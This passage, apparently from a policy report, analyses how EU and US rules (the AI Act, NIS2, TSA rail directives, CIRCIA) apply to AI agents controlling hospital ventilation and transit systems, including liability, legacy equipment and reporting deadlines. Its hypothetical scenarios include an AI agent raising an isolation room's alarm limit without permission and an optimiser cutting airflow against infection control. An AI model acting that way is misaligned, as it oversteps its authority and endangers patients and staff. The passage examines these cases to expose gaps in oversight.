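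The Omnibus also narrowed the meaning of a safety component in a regulated product. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, AI used only for purposes such as convenience, automation or performance optimisation no longer counts as one unless its failure would endanger health or safety. An energy optimiser built into a regulated ventilation unit might therefore be exempt in an office, but in an isolation room it could let infectious air into the corridor, so the manufacturer would find it harder to argue that it affects only energy use.

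When the high-risk duties begin, the supplier of the alarm filter will have to manage its risks, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. The hospital will have to follow the supplier's instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the filter, keep its logs and tell the supplier about serious incidents. A hospital or integrator that changes an AI system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the supplier's duties.

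The EU's revised Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, an injured patient could claim compensation from the maker of defective AI software without proving negligence, but would still have to show that a defect caused the injury.

### A transit operator

American rail operators must follow security orders that the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) issued in 2021 and 2022. No permanent rule has replaced the orders, and TSA's *Revision of Agency Information Collection Activity Under OMB Review* (2026) confirms that they remain in effect. TSA's *SD 1582-21-01C* (2024) sets out the 2021 order for passenger services, which requires higher-risk railways and rail transit systems to appoint a cybersecurity coordinator, keep an incident response plan and report incidents to the Cybersecurity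 and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours.

The 2022 order goes further but applies only to certain freight and passenger railways. They must segment their networks so that OT keeps running safely after an intruder compromises office systems, according to a summary published by Alaska Railroad. The order also requires them to apply security patches "in a timely manner", based on risk, according to Railway Age's *TSA Releases Rail Cybersecurity Directive*. A metro operator covered only by the 2021 order must report an attack but may not be federally required to segment its network. TSA only recommends measures to operators outside both orders.

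In November 2024, TSA (2024) proposed a permanent rule that would require higher-risk operators to run a full cyber risk programme. It would cover about 293 operators, including 34 passenger railways and public transport agencies, and shorten the reporting time to 24 hours. The rule was still not final in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026).

These orders bind the operator, not the companies that supply its station screens, its AI agent or the connection between them. The operator therefore has to pass the duties on to these suppliers by contract. It also has to decide which systems are critical. An operator that considers only train movements could leave the passenger screens off its list, even though a false platform number can endanger a crowd.

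In the EU, NIS2 covers rail operators as well as hospitals. ERTMS Users Group's *Legacy Security Measures* (2026) applies NIS2's requirements to older signalling, starting with a risk analysis of the equipment already in place. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most screens and cameras that an operator buys. The AI Act's infrastructure list includes road traffic but not railways, and the Act leaves AI in railway equipment mostly to rail law. An AI agent that writes platform directions may therefore not be high-risk under the Act. A camera system that identifies passengers by their faces would fall under the Act's separate rules on biometrics.

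### A general-purpose agent that nobody sold as a device

The hospital might instead use a general-purpose agent whose terms exclude medical use, and the integrator might give it a tool for changing ward temperatures. In the United States, no one would need FDA permission for this. In the EU, the integrator or the hospital would take on a supplier's duties only if the new use is high-risk, and ventilation control might not be.

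Six months later, someone lets the agent read the patient monitors and tell nurses which patient to see next. It now has a medical purpose, but the hospital has bought nothing new that would prompt a legal review. The hospital could catch such changes itself by asking, each time the agent gains a tool or data source, whether it has become a medical device.

EU law does apply directly to developers of the largest general-purpose models. They must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and the Omnibus gave that office power to demand information, order remedies and impose fines, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*. However, reporting an incident to the office does not itself warn the hospital.

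### Equipment sold before the rules

Product laws mostly apply to new products, while hospitals keep equipment for a decade or more. Section 524B has applied to new applications since 29 March 2023, according to Censinet's *FDA cybersecurity guidance medical device reporting rules*. A monitor that FDA cleared in 2019 can stay at the bedside without meeting the section's requirements. The maker can also keep selling that model until it makes a change that needs a new application.

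The EU has similar exemptions. The AI Act includes a grace period for high-risk systems already on the market, and the Omnibus clarified its scope, as Cuatrecasas explain. Most of the Cyber Resilience Act won't apply to a controller sold before 11 December 2027 unless someone substantially modifies it. The reporting duty does cover older products, so a manufacturer must report that attackers are exploiting a controller it stopped selling years ago, but it doesn't have to write a patch.

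Duties on the operator fill part of this gap. NIS2 and the TSA orders apply to a network regardless of when its equipment was bought. An operator that can't patch an old controller must reduce the risk another way, such as by isolating the controller. The United States has no equivalent order for hospital ventilation.

### When the developer learns before the hospital

Reporting deadlines usually start when an organisation learns of an incident, not when it happens. Under CIRCIA, the 72 hours start when a covered organisation reasonably believes a reportable incident has occurred. According to Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure*, reasonable belief requires some facts but not a confirmed conclusion.

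Suppose an AI agent raises an isolation room's alarm limit without permission on 1 March. The hospital's engineer blames a faulty sensor and resets it. The AI developer finds the command in its logs on 20 May and tells the hospital on 3 June. The hospital's report is then due on 6 June, so a report filed 97 days after the event would still be on time.

During the 14 days before it told the hospital, the developer could have been the only party that knew. CIRCIA places the reporting duty on the organisation that experiences an incident, and the developer could argue that nothing happened to its own systems. OpenAI's delay in telling the Australian government about the Medicare intrusion shows that such delays can occur. A contract could require the developer to warn the hospital within 24 hours, but when an agent reaches the hospital over the internet from someone else's project, its developer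 has no contract with the hospital.

An AI system's error may not be reportable. The definition quoted in the National Law Review covers events that jeopardise information or systems "without lawful authority", but an optimiser that halves a hospital's airflow because its goal omits infection control has the hospital's permission to change the fans. CISA might therefore never learn of the mistake, even though it could endanger more people than a stolen file.

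### Arguments over stricter duties

Supporters of binding rules can point to the years before 2021, when TSA issued only voluntary guidelines for transport operators. The Congressional Research Service reports that TSA didn't track whether operators followed them, and that critics called the approach unenforceable and uneven in practice. Prompt reporting of attacks also gives other owners time to prepare, as one Belgian refrigeration company began to do after the French supermarket attack.

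The rail industry has argued that the orders were unnecessary. In 2021, Thomas Farmer of the Association of American Railroads told Congress that TSA had not answered the industry's proposal for cooperation, according to Progressive Railroading's *TSA’s new rail-cybersecurity directives are unnecessary, AAR’s Farmer tells Congress*. Operators also object to sending similar reports to several agencies on different deadlines. CIRCIA would allow one report to serve two agencies, but only if the agencies have a formal agreement and similar enough requirements.

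Costs vary greatly with the kind of duty. The Congressional Research Service gives an estimate of $1.4 billion over 11 years for CIRCIA's reporting rule, which would cover about 316,000 organisations, or roughly $400 per organisation a year. The estimate for TSA's proposed security programme is $2.14 billion over ten years, or about $730,000 a year for each of the 293 operators. Individual costs differ widely from these averages, since most organisations covered by CIRCIA may have nothing to report in a given year. The averages also do not measure how much harm either rule would prevent.

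Paperwork estimates can change substantially within months. In its September 2026 notice, TSA estimated that its existing orders required 22,167 hours of paperwork a year from 67 operators, or about 330 hours each. Its April notice had estimated 210,684 hours for 846 operators.

Patching rules create work for hospitals that doesn't appear in a manufacturer's budget. If 400 patient monitors each need four updates a year, and a technician spends 45 minutes installing and checking each update, that takes 1,200 hours, or about two-thirds of one person's working year. Each monitor is also out of use during the update. A strict deadline could push staff to skip the checks, which would make a faulty update more dangerous. TSA's risk-based wording avoids this problem but gives inspectors less to enforce.

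Delay can also be reasonable. The EU postponed its high-risk AI duties because technical standards and assessment bodies were not ready, and hospitals can't buy assessed products until someone can assess them. But hospitals can install unassessed AI in the meantime, and systems already on the market may benefit from the grace period. Waiting makes more sense for complex certification than for simple duties that need no new technical standard, such as telling buyers whether a product can send commands to equipment or warning owners when an agent has changed their equipment.
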